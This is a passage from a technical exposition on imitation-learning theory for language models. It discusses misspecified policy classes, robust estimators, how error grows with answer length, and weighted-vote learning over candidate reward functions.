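log(|Π|/δ)/m + the smallest squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator to any policy in Π

Unlike the bounds for maximum likelihood, this bound requires no limit on probability ratios. Its constant does not depend on the length of the answer.

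*Rates of convergence of rho-estimators for sets of densities satisfying shape constraints* (2015) interprets this kind of guarantee in terms of a simple distribution close to the true one. The ρ-estimator's error is about what it would be if the simple distribution were the truth, plus a small penalty for the distance between the two. *Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance* (2017) shows, in an example with one unknown parameter, that the estimate still converges to the right value at rate 1/n with n observations, as long as contamination stays below one half. *Robust Bayes-Like Estimation* (2017) develops a Bayesian counterpart and notes that robustness in Hellinger distance implies robustness in total variation.

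A simpler method, named after the statistician Henry Scheffé, works directly with total variation distance. To compare two policies, it finds the answers that the first makes more likely than the second does, then selects the policy whose total probability for those answers is closer to their frequency in the demonstrations. Answer a is the only one that P makes more likely than Q does. The demonstrator gives a 99% of the time, P almost always, and Q half the time, so the method selects P. The selected policy is at most three times as far from the demonstrator as the better of the two, plus sampling error.

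These methods require much more computation than maximum likelihood, which scores each policy once. The ρ-estimator compares every policy with every other, or about a trillion comparisons for a million policies. A neural network has too many parameter settings to list, so the developer would have to train one network to minimise the score while searching for the rival that maximises it. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical compared with ordinary training. Scheffé's method also requires each policy's total probability for a set of answers, which for text means summing over an enormous number of strings or estimating the total from samples.

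The ρ-estimator is practical to compute when it has only a few policies to compare. Rohatgi and colleagues propose splitting the demonstrations into parts, training one policy by maximum likelihood on each of half the parts, and using the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among these policies. For a 5% failure probability, their formula gives about eight parts, so only four policies are trained. This protects against a rare slip that happens to fall in one part, but not against a bad KL projection, because maximum likelihood will select that projection on every part with enough data.

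If the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues also suggest mixing a small share of the demonstrator's probabilities into each policy's before computing the log-loss. With a share of 1%, P's log-loss falls from 1.15 to 0.09 while Q's falls only from 0.73 to 0.72, so training selects P. This method can't be used with human demonstrators because their probabilities aren't available.

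None of these methods solves the problem with the two mark schemes. The squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is 1.800 to the wrong policy and 1.801 to the right one. The total variation distances are 0.9900 and 0.9901. So even an estimator that always found the closest policy by either measure would choose the one with 1% accuracy.

No other rule for choosing between the two policies would be reliable either. If the smaller reward were the true one, the demonstrator could still give the shared answer every time, and the training data would be identical. A rule that always picks the same policy from these data is therefore right about 1% of the time under one of the two rewards, and a coin flip is right only about 50% of the time. A learner that can go outside the class has a much easier task, because it can repeat the demonstrated answer, which is correct under both rewards.

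## How misspecification grows with the length of the answer

When the policy class excludes the demonstrator, maximum likelihood can produce a good policy for short answers and a bad one for long answers, even if the questions and the available policies stay the same. H denotes the number of tokens in an answer.

### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that at every position the demonstrator chooses between two equally correct words, giving the first a probability of 0.9, while a policy gives it 0.85. The squared Hellinger distance for one token is 0.0058. If the choices are independent, 1 − D²/2 multiplies across tokens, just as it multiplied across demonstrations in the proof of the finite-class guarantee. Over the whole answer,

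D² = 2 − 2 × (1 − 0.0058/2)^H

D² is 0.057 for 10 tokens, 0.50 for 100 and 1.53 for 500, and its maximum is 2. When D² is small, it is roughly H times its value for one token, where H is the number of tokens.

The training method is at fault for this growth only if the class contains a policy that stays close to the demonstrator over whole answers and training selects a different one. If no policy in the class can do better at any position, every learner that stays in the class ends up at least as far from the demonstrator.

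### What the demonstrator's prefixes leave out

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but when it answers a new question, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written. Suppose the demonstrations for the baker's problem always continue "6 × 12 =" with "72", and the model writes "62" once in a thousand times. No training or held-out demonstration contains "6 × 12 = 62", so the log-loss on either set is the same whether the model would then correct the slip or subtract 50 from 62 and answer 12.

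Suppose an answer has 100 steps and earns one point for each correct step, and a model has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step. The model loses 0.1 points on average if it recovers immediately after each slip, but 4.9 if it gets every step wrong after the first one. The classical bound of Ross and Bagnell, which Rajaraman and colleagues give as order εH² for an error rate of ε per step over H steps, allows a loss of 10 points here.

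If the reward instead scores the whole answer from 0 to 1, a model that makes a mistake and corrects it may still score 1. But Rohatgi and colleagues point out that for text, the worst loss of value over all such rewards exactly equals the total variation distance. One such reward assigns 0 to any answer that the model produces more often than the demonstrator does, including answers with a corrected mistake.

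### The approximation ratio

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage that training does under misspecification by the *approximation ratio*: the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator, divided by that of the best policy in the class. More precisely, an algorithm achieves a ratio of C if, for every demonstrator,

D² of the learned policy ≤ C × (D² of the best policy in Π) + a statistical term

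where the statistical term vanishes as demonstrations accumulate.

Suppose the best policy in the class has a D² of 0.0001, so it loses at most one percentage point of value. If the ratio is 100, the learned policy's D² can be as high as 0.01 even with unlimited data. The learned policy could then lose up to ten percentage points, or up to one if the demonstrator never errs.

The previous section showed that the ratio for maximum likelihood can be arbitrarily large when policies give some answers almost no probability. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this ratio is at least of order H even when every policy gives every demonstrated token a reasonable probability.

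### How log-loss comes to prefer the worse policy

An answer can be no worse than completely wrong, but log-loss adds a penalty for each of its tokens. The lower bound exploits this difference. The demonstrator answers common and occasional questions with H copies of the token "a", and rare questions with H copies of "b". The class contains two policies:

- The better policy copies the demonstrator except on rare questions, where it gives each "b" a probability of only 1/W, whatever tokens came before.
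- The worse policy copies the demonstrator except on occasional questions, where it mistakenly starts with "b" 20% of the time.

The table takes W = 10 and makes 0.01% of questions rare.

| Tokens per answer | Share of occasional questions | Log-loss, better policy | Log-loss, worse policy | Error rate, better policy | Error rate, worse policy | Ratio of squared Hellinger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
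| 10 | 0.23% | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.01% | 0.46% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01% | 4.6% | 243 |

With enough data, maximum likelihood selects the worse policy in every row. The construction makes occasional questions more common as answers get longer, because the growing penalty on rare questions lets the worse policy make more mistakes elsewhere and still be selected. If the share of occasional questions stays at 2.3%, maximum likelihood selects the better policy for answers of up to 22 tokens and the worse one for longer answers.

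The ratio in this example is about 0.11 × H log W. Rohatgi and colleagues' upper limit also grows by a factor of H, from order (log W)/δ for one-token answers to (H log W)/δ. With the softmax scores from the previous section, H log W is about 25,000 for a 500-token answer. Even before dividing by δ, the bound is uninformative unless the best policy's D² is below about 0.00008.

If some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, the bound from the previous section applies to the MLE with no factor of H, which prevents the amplification. In the example with 100 tokens, the chi-squared divergence is about 10^96 for the better policy and 0.006 for the worse one. Maximum likelihood therefore satisfies the bound, but the policy closest in chi-squared divergence is the worse one.

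This condition gets harder to meet as answers get longer. If tokens are independent, 1 + χ² for the whole answer is the product of 1 + χ² for each token, so a χ² divergence of 0.001 at each of 500 tokens becomes about 0.65 for the whole answer.

### Changing the loss one token at a time

Developers would rather make a small change to the usual loss than adopt a new kind of algorithm. Two of the remedies from the previous section help, but neither removes the factor of H. Splitting the data and choosing among the trained policies removes the division by δ, leaving a ratio of order H log W. Mixing some of the demonstrator's probability into the policy's at each token removes the dependence on W, leaving a ratio of order H log(Hm)/δ for m demonstrations.

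The effect of mixing the policy with the demonstrator depends on whether the developer mixes the probabilities of individual tokens or of whole answers. In the 100-token example with equal shares, mixing token by token gives each "b" on a rare question probability 0.55 under the better policy. The better policy's log-loss is then 0.0060 and the worse policy's is 0.0024, so training still selects the worse one. With whole-answer mixing, the loss on a question is at most log 2, even if the policy's answer is completely wrong. The better policy's log-loss drops to 0.00007 and training selects it.

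Rohatgi and colleagues prove that whole-answer mixing keeps the ratio constant however long the answer is. But the resulting loss is not a sum over tokens, and they know of no efficient way to minimise it, even for simple models.

They also prove that every token-by-token loss has a ratio of order H for some policy class. In the proof, the learner chooses its policy for position 1, then for position 2, and so on. At each position it knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to that point, so there is no sampling error, and it can take its own earlier choices into account. It doesn't know what the demonstrator does at later positions.

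In the example where this learner fails, the demonstrator answers every question with the same secret string of H bits. The questions are also strings of H bits, all equally likely. At each position, the learner must guess the whole secret string. Its policy writes the guess's bit for that position, unless the question equals the guess, when it writes an error symbol instead. Each distinct guess therefore puts an error symbol in the answer to one question.

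The best policy uses the secret string as its guess throughout and fails on one question. The learner sees the secret only one bit at a time. With 20 bits, if it keeps each guess until a new bit contradicts it, it makes 10.5 different guesses on average and so fails on 10.5 questions. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any such learner has an expected ratio of at least H/8, or 2.5 here.

The weakness of this example is that the errors are very small. With 20 bits there are more than a million questions, so failing on 10.5 of them is an error rate of 0.001%. The best policy's error is always 2^(−H), and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the barrier holds when misspecification is large enough to matter in practice. The log-loss example in the table avoids this limitation but applies only to log-loss.

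### What any efficient algorithm can achieve

An algorithm that does not minimise a token-by-token loss might still be fast and achieve a small ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues study this possibility using the simplified language model from earlier, in which training adjusts d weights on frozen features. Maximum likelihood on split data runs in polynomial time here, and its ratio is of order H if the scores and the vocabulary are bounded.

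They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better, assuming that *learning parities with noise*, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Each example in this problem is a random string of n bits with a label that records whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. A fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. The task is to distinguish these labels from coin flips. The fastest known algorithm takes time exponential in n/log n, and they assume that no algorithm is much faster.

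The proof spreads one noisy label over a long answer. Suppose each of 10,000 tokens independently matches the true label 51% of the time. A single token gives almost no information about the label, but the majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Some policy in the class comes close to this demonstrator. A fast algorithm with a small enough ratio would also produce a policy that comes close, and we could then use that policy to recover the secret subset.

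This rules out any ratio of the form exp((log max(d, H))^(1−c)) for a fixed c above zero, even with a vocabulary of two tokens. When d is comparable to H, such a ratio grows more slowly than any fixed power of H, so a ratio of √H remains possible. The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner with access to the demonstrator's probabilities, which a developer can have when training on a teacher model's output.

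For a two-token vocabulary, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and achieves a ratio of order H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the data and time it needs grow very quickly with K. Choosing K = H^(1/3) lowers the ratio to order H^(2/3) but raises the running time to roughly exp(H^(2/3)).

With unlimited computation, the ρ-estimator achieves a constant ratio, so the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid amplification. The difficulty is extracting that information with limited computation. The ratio in the proof is 68, however, so the guarantee is uninformative once the best policy's D² exceeds 0.03.

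| Method | Order of the ratio | Requirements and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | (H log W)/δ | Demonstrator's token probabilities at most W times the policy's |
| Log-loss on split data | H log W | The same limit W |
| Log-loss with token-by-token mixing | H log(Hm)/δ | Access to the demonstrator's probabilities |
| Learning K tokens at a time | H/K | Two-token vocabulary and frozen features; cost rises steeply with K |
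| Log-loss with whole-answer mixing | Constant | Access to the demonstrator's probabilities; no known efficient method |
| ρ-estimator | Constant | No known efficient method |

### Letting the learner interact

All these methods learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. Researchers in robotics often let the learner act during training, so that it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compare three levels of access. In each case the learner plays against a second model that looks for measurable differences between its behaviour and the demonstrator's. If the remaining difference is ε per step, the total reward lost over H steps is at most of the following order:

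- εH² if the learner has only the demonstrations.
- εH if it can also produce complete attempts of its own, which the second model compares with the demonstrations.
- εuH if it can also ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it gets itself into, where u is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake.

A "cliff" example shows why it helps to use the learner's complete attempts. The learner has a 1% chance of stepping off a cliff at the first of 100 steps, and it can never climb back. On the demonstrator's path, the learner differs from the demonstrator only at that first step, so the average difference is 0.01% per step. The learner's own attempts also include the 99 steps at the bottom of the cliff after a fall, so the average difference rises to 1%, which reflects the full effect of falling.

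For text, some of this access is easy to get, because the model can generate its own answers and start from any prefix. Asking the demonstrator is also easy if it is another model, but a human demonstrator has to continue the model's half-finished and possibly mistaken answers.

Swamy and colleagues assume that the class contains the demonstrator, although they list a restricted class among the reasons why ε may not reach zero. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward that separates the learner from the demonstrator and improving the policy under that reward. To avoid searching every possible sequence of actions, it restarts the learner from situations in the demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations, the total reward lost is at most

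H × e + H² × (optimisation error) + H × √(log |R| / n)

where n is the number of rounds, R is a reward class that contains the true reward, and e measures how restrictive the policy class is. To find e, compare the improvement available from the best action in each demonstrated situation with the best improvement that a policy in the class can make, and take the largest gap over all policies and rewards. A class can have a small e without containing the demonstrator, as long as it offers a different action that is nearly as good.

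The misspecification term is linear in H, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe it, if e stays constant as answers get longer. But e can be as large as H, and the term is then quadratic. We also can't compare this bound directly with the approximation ratio, because e measures missed improvements under a reward and the ratio compares distances between distributions.

Restarting from the demonstrator's situations can also waste effort. A model might learn to finish a half-written proof that it could never have started. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that restarts should cover the situations that the best policy in the class would reach, and suggest taking those situations from weaker demonstrators that share the learner's limitations. Such restarts improved learning in their experiments with simulated robots, including one in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route.

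Interaction doesn't help in every case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues (2024) for classes of up to 2^H policies. In the worst case, the number of queries a learner needs is proportional to the size of the class, even if queries can show how good each action is for the expert. With H = 30 steps, that can mean about a billion queries. Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier also applies to interactive methods that settle the policy one position at a time, and the researchers leave open whether other interactive methods can overcome it.

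Small errors can compound much more in physical control than in text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs an example in which a small initial error can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a threshold. At that rate, an error that stayed below the threshold would grow about 400-fold over 100 steps. A robot's position can drift gradually in this way, whereas a written token either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't.

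### How far the worst case describes language models

In the log-loss example, the better policy gives the hundredth "b" the same low probability as the first. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens, so they usually adapt. If the better policy gave the first "b" a probability of 0.1 and every later "b" a probability of 1, its average log-loss would be 0.00023 at any length, and maximum likelihood would select it in every row of the table. This kind of amplification requires the model to keep giving the demonstrator's tokens low probability throughout the answer. That could happen if the demonstrator relied on a document that the model can't see, but it is less likely if the only difference is a choice of language or format, which the first few words reveal.

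The approximation ratio may also be the wrong thing to measure for long answers. In the example with two equally correct words, a policy that was off by five percentage points at each position had a D² of 1.53 after 500 tokens. If that were the best policy in the class, even a ratio of 1.4 would allow D² to reach its maximum of 2, so no method in the table would have a meaningful guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. It is more relevant to short answers and to training a student model that can nearly reproduce its teacher.

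The policy in that example also loses no value, despite its distance from the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that distances between distributions may overstate the loss of value when the reward has a known structure.

These results are theoretical. They show that misspecification can cause errors to grow with length, not that it does so in any particular language model. Worse performance on longer answers doesn't establish that misspecification is the cause, since Foster and colleagues saw it in their bracket task even though the policy class contained the demonstrator. Stronger evidence would be another setting of the same model's parameters that has a higher log-loss than the trained model but is closer to the demonstrator over whole answers. That would show that the model could have done better and that minimizing log-loss led training away from the better policy.

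## Learning from a class of reward functions instead

All the guarantees so far require a policy class that contains the demonstrator or a policy close to it. Joshi and colleagues drop this requirement. They assume that the rule for correct answers belongs to a small, known reward class R, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. In the baker's problem, the learner needs a list of mark schemes that includes the true one, but it doesn't need a model of whether the pupil multiplies or counts trays, or of how the pupil writes.

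Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption, as the two counterexamples with candidate rewards showed. Joshi and colleagues instead propose a method that takes a weighted vote of the candidate rewards on each answer and adjusts the weights after each demonstration, without ever computing a likelihood.

### Why the assumption is weaker

If the demonstrator is always right, we can turn any small policy class Π that contains it into a class of at most |Π| rewards. Each policy π in Π defines a reward that accepts exactly the answers to which π gives positive probability. The true reward may not be in this class, but the demonstrator's reward is a safe substitute because it accepts only answers the demonstrator might give, all of which are correct. A learner that satisfies the substitute 99% of the time is therefore right at least 99% of the time.

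So a method that works for every small reward class also works for every small policy class, with the same number of demonstrations. The converse fails because the class of two rewards, strict and lenient, allowed infinitely many policies. This is why Joshi and colleagues call their assumption strictly weaker.

They make that claim only for demonstrators who are always right (or, with graded rewards, always give one of the best answers). If the demonstrator gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, the substitute reward accepts that answer too, and a learner could satisfy it perfectly by giving the wrong answer every time. The comparison is also of little use for a teacher model that samples from softmax probabilities. Such a model gives every string some probability, so it is always right only if every string is correct.

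### Majority voting among consistent rewards

Joshi and colleagues first study a learner that receives questions one at a time. It answers each question and then sees one correct demonstration, but it isn't told whether its own answer was correct. An answer that differs from the demonstration may still be correct. The learner aims to make few mistakes over the whole sequence.

An obvious rule is to keep the rewards consistent with the demonstrations so far and give the answer that most of them accept. This solves both earlier counterexamples before the learner has seen any data. With the strict and lenient rewards, answer 0 gets two votes and answer 1 gets one. With the two mark schemes that share a single answer, that answer gets two votes and every other answer gets at most one.

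In general, majority voting makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes. If some answer is acceptable under every consistent reward, the rule gives such an answer, which is correct because the true reward is always consistent. A mistake is therefore possible only when no answer is acceptable under every consistent reward. The demonstration is then unacceptable under at least one of them, and that reward is eliminated. The true reward is never eliminated, so this can happen at most |R| − 1 times.

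That is a poor guarantee for a large class. In binary classification, where only one answer is correct, each mistake made by majority voting eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. When several answers can be correct, a candidate can label both the learner's wrong answer and the demonstration as correct, so the mistake does not eliminate it.

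Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which this happens repeatedly. There are 500 questions, two possible answers and 1,001 candidate rewards. The true reward accepts only answer 1. The other 1,000 candidates form pairs, one for each question. Both members of a pair accept only answer 0 on their own question and accept both answers on the other 499. On the first question, answer 0 gets 1,000 votes and answer 1 gets 999, so the learner answers 0 and is wrong. The demonstration eliminates only the pair for that question. On the second question the vote is 998 to 997, so the learner is wrong again, and the same pattern continues through all 500 questions.

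The rule also fails on this class when the training questions are a random sample. With 250 demonstrations or fewer, its accuracy is at most 50%. So the number of demonstrations it needs can grow in proportion to |R|, which is exponential in the number of parameters.

### Doubling the rewards that lose the vote

A small change brings the number of mistakes down to log₂|R|. Every candidate reward starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

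1. It gives the answer for which the accepting rewards have the largest total weight.
2. After seeing the demonstration, it sets the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstration to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every other reward that rejects the answer it gave.

The learner doubles these weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong. But if the true reward's weight is among those doubled, the answer was wrong, and the true reward now counts for more in later votes.

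Suppose four candidate rewards accept {a}, {a}, {a, b} and {b}, respectively, on some question. Answer a gets three votes and b gets two, so the learner answers a. The demonstrator then gives b.

| Answers the reward accepts | Weight before | Accepts the learner's answer, a | Accepts the demonstration, b | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| {a} | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| {a, b} | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
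| {b} | 1 | No | Yes | 2 |

The total weight has fallen from 4 to 3. If the same question comes up again, b wins by 3 to 1.

The total weight can never rise, and the mistake bound follows from this. Doubling adds the combined weight of the rewards that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer. The learner removes at least the combined weight of the rewards that accept its answer but reject the demonstration. Because the learner's answer won the vote, the rewards accepting it weigh at least as much as the rewards accepting the demonstration. Subtracting the weight of the rewards that accept both answers leaves this inequality intact, so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds.

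The total starts at |R| and so never exceeds |R|. The true reward never drops to zero, because it accepts every demonstration, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the total, so

2^M ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂|R|

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence of questions.

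In the example with 1,001 candidates, the weighted rule makes at most two mistakes instead of 500. Answer 1 loses the first vote by 1,000 to 999, as it does under majority voting, but the weighted rule then doubles the true reward's weight. The second vote is a tie at 998. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way, the true reward's weight rises to 4, and answer 1 wins the third vote by 998 to 996 and every vote after that.

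### Using a fixed training set

Fine-tuning normally starts from a fixed set of m demonstrations. To apply the weighted rule to this set, the learner goes through it once and saves its current policy before each demonstration. It then answers each new question with one of the m saved policies, picked at random.

Each training question is drawn independently of the earlier ones, so the learner's chance of a mistake on it equals the error rate of its current policy. Averaged over training sets, the final error rate is therefore at most the maximum number of mistakes divided by m, the number of demonstrations. For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 19/10,000, or 0.19%.

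Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any demonstrator who always gives a best answer:

loss of value ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to 0.027. Its constants are loose, but it does not depend on the number of possible or correct answers. By contrast, the overlap guarantee for maximum likelihood was useless for an essay with a million acceptable versions.

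The bound still requires the questions to be drawn independently, but not the demonstrations. It holds even if annotators read one another's work or deliberately choose the least informative correct answer. The proof for maximum likelihood in a small policy class, by contrast, relied on independent demonstrations.

The final policy is a random mixture, and there may be no single reward in R that accepts all of its outputs. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic policy, or one that only gives answers accepted by a single reward in R, could do as well with as few demonstrations.

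### Infinite lists of candidates

The bound is useless if R is infinite, but the learner can still make few mistakes if it gives the candidates unequal starting weights. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) uses such weights for a related problem. An adversary reveals strings one by one from an unknown language, defined as an infinite set of strings, and the generator must keep producing new strings from the same language.

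Each language on the list enters the vote in some round with its starting weight, and from then on the learner zeroes and doubles weights as before. The number of mistakes is at most the number of rounds before the true language enters, plus log₂(W/w), where W is the total starting weight and w is the true language's starting weight. For example, suppose the i-th language has starting weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that all the weights sum to 1, and the first 2^t languages take part in round t. If the true language is number 1,000, the learner makes at most 9 + 19 = 28 mistakes.

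Kleinberg and colleagues note that the same argument bounds the number of mistakes for infinite lists of reward functions. The bound is small only if the true reward comes early in the list, so the developer needs some idea in advance of which rewards are plausible. The number of mistakes also trades off against the time of the last one. If the true reward is at position i, any generator that matches the best earlier guarantees on when mistakes stop must make a number of mistakes proportional to i on some lists, while the weighted rule makes a number proportional to log i.

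### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Setting weights to zero is dangerous if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, because a single wrong demonstration eliminates the true reward for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a gentler update for imperfect demonstrators. Under a given reward, an answer's shortfall is the gap between what it earns and what the best available answer would earn. After each demonstration, the learner multiplies the reward's weight by

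(1 + γ)^(shortfall of the learner's answer) × (1 − γ)^(shortfall of the demonstration)

where γ is between 0 and 1. In the example with four rewards, γ = 0.5 gives weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The total still never rises, but every candidate can recover.

The price is a slower rate. If the demonstrator's average shortfall is at most Δ, and the learner sets γ accordingly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

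loss of value ≤ 2√(6Δ(8 log|R| + 6 log(2/δ)) / m) + (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.083 for a demonstrator that errs 1% of the time and 0.59 for an arbitrary one. With a million demonstrations, these figures fall to 0.006 and 0.057. Maximum likelihood over a small, well-specified policy class also has a fast rate when the demonstrator is perfect, and the rate gradually slows as the demonstrator makes more errors. Chakraborty and Ma prove that no learner that gives one answer per question can avoid the slow term in general.

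### Earlier work on weighting rewards

Much of this method has a precedent in an algorithm that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they learned of it while preparing their own paper. Syed and Schapire's agent acts over many steps in an environment whose dynamics it knows, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. If each candidate reward counts as one feature, their algorithm also keeps a weight for each candidate, finds the best policy for the weighted sum and then adjusts the weights by multiplication.

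Joshi and colleagues believe that this analysis, adapted to questions and answers, limits the loss of value to order √(log|R|/m). Logarithmic dependence on the size of the reward class was therefore already achievable in 2007. Their newer contribution is a faster rate for perfect demonstrators, which can require about a hundred times fewer demonstrations for a target loss of 1%. Their method also needs only one pass through the data, whereas Syed and Schapire's rereads all of it for each update.

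A 2025 method by Moulin, Neu and Viano keeps weights over policies rather than over reward functions. Joshi and colleagues estimate that its loss shrinks only as the fourth root of (log|R| × log|Y| / m), where |Y| is the number of possible answers. For answers of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log|Y| is about 5,800.

All these methods use the weights to hedge across possible reward functions. After each update, the weighted sum of rewards favours answers that would correct the current policy's possible failures, and the learner improves its policy to increase that sum. The weights need not converge to the true reward, which the demonstrations may be unable to identify.

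### Returning more than one answer

Software often shows a user several drafts or runs several candidate programs against tests. The pass@k score fits these cases because it credits the best of k answers. Joshi and colleagues extend the weighted rule to this score for a demonstrator that is always right. The learner chooses its first answer by the usual vote, its second by a vote among only the rewards that reject the first, and so on. If a reward accepts the demonstration but none of the k answers, the learner then multiplies that reward's weight by k + 1 instead of 2. The number of mistakes is at most the base-(k + 1) logarithm of |R|. For a million candidates, the limit falls from 19 with one answer to 12 with two and 6 with nine. They also prove that no method can improve on this order in general.

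Chakraborty and Ma find that allowing a second answer helps more when the demonstrator is imperfect. To reach a target loss of ε, a learner that gives one answer may need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. For a learner that gives two, on the order of 1/ε is enough, however bad the demonstrator is.

In the two-answer example, the demonstrator is right with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which for ε = 0.01 is the 52% case from earlier. A learner that can give only one answer has to find out which answer is slightly more common. If ε falls to 0.001, the demonstrator's accuracy falls to 50.2%, and the learner needs about a hundred times as many demonstrations to detect the difference. A learner that can give two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both.

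A second answer also helps with larger reward classes because of how the learner updates the candidates' weights. A candidate is "behind" on a question if it accepts the demonstration but not the learner's answer, and "ahead" if it accepts the learner's answer but not the demonstration. With a single answer, the vote guarantees only that the total weight of the candidates ahead is at least that of the candidates behind. To keep the total weight of all candidates from rising, the learner can multiply the weights of those behind by 1 + γ only if it multiplies the weights of those ahead by 1 − γ. A candidate that is behind once and ahead once ends up with 1 − γ² times its original weight. If the learner and an imperfect demonstrator beat each other equally often under the true reward, the true reward gradually loses weight, and its weight no longer gives a fixed limit on how often the learner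 falls behind.

When the learner chooses two answers by successive votes, the candidates under which it is ahead weigh at least twice as much as those under which it is behind. It can then multiply the weights of the second group by 1.5 and those of the first by only 0.75. If the learner is behind once and ahead once under a candidate, that candidate ends with 1.125 times its original weight. Chakraborty and Ma use this asymmetry to prove that, under the true reward, the number of questions on which the learner is behind exceeds the number on which it is ahead by at most log|R| / log 1.5. For a million candidates, this bound is 34, however long training lasts and however often the demonstrator errs. For graded rewards, they apply the same argument to a series of thresholds, such as whether an answer earns at least 0.1, at least 0.2 and so on.

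The table gives the number of demonstrations that guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, for a million candidates and an arbitrary demonstrator. The first row follows from the bound of Joshi and colleagues, and the other rows follow from the bounds of Chakraborty and Ma.

| Answers per question | To match the demonstrator under the true reward | To match it under every candidate reward at once |
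|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 million | 32 million |
| 2 | 7,000 | 11,100 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 6,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, and some of the gap between the first two rows comes from looser constants in the single-answer bound. Nearly all the benefit comes from the second answer. The last column is for a developer who has several plausible standards and wants one policy that meets them all. Further answers help less in that case, and Chakraborty and Ma prove that for small enough ε the full factor of log|R| is unavoidable for every k.

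Scoring the best of several answers describes the task fairly only if something can identify that answer, such as a user or a program that checks proofs. Chakraborty and Ma do not analyse a checker that makes mistakes. They also leave open the case where the k answers are independent samples from one policy, which is how people usually draw several answers from a language model. Independent samples may all satisfy the same candidates, whereas with successive votes, each new answer is chosen to satisfy candidates that the earlier answers did not.

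### What demonstrations cannot teach

Any finite reward class is learnable, but a very large one can require an impractical number of demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues study which large or infinite classes are learnable at all, and compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows how much a demonstration leaves out. Every candidate reward except one accepted answer 1, and the exception accepted 2 and 3. The demonstrator never gave answer 1, and no learner could guarantee better than two-thirds accuracy. A single question with its full list of correct answers would be enough for the learner to answer correctly from then on. It could always answer 1 if the list contained 1, and always answer 2 otherwise. Asking a marker once whether answer 1 is correct would work just as well. But if the supply of questions is unlimited, no number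 of demonstrations is enough.

When there are finitely many possible answers and at most ℓ correct ones per question, the condition for learning from demonstrations concerns the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 rewards. Larger groups add no further requirement. To see why, suppose a collection of sets, each with at most ℓ answers, has no answer in common. Pick any one set and, for each of its answers, another set that lacks that answer. This gives at most ℓ + 1 sets, which already have no answer in common.

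Even for learnable classes, the number of demonstrations needed can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, as Hanneke and colleagues prove. For ℓ = 2, their construction can be pictured as a 100 × 100 board, where each square is a question with possible answers 1 and 2. A coin flip for each square decides the demonstrator's answer, which is always correct. The other answer is also correct, except on some squares in one hidden row and one hidden column. In the hidden row, 1 is wrong wherever the demonstrator answers 2, and in the hidden column, 2 is wrong wherever the demonstrator answers 1.

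The learner can't infer the hidden row or column from the demonstrations. On a square that is not in the training data, either answer has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and the learner can only reduce its overall error by seeing more squares. To halve the error to 0.25%, it has to see half the board, which takes about 6,900 random demonstrations. On a 1,000 × 1,000 board, the error on an unseen square is ten times smaller, but halving the overall error takes about 690,000 demonstrations, a hundred times as many.

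Full lists of correct answers make this task easy. Any square whose list contains only answer 2 reveals the hidden row, and a sample of 600 random squares from the smaller board has about a 95% chance of including one. If the learner then answers 2 in that row and 1 everywhere else, it is wrong on at most one square.

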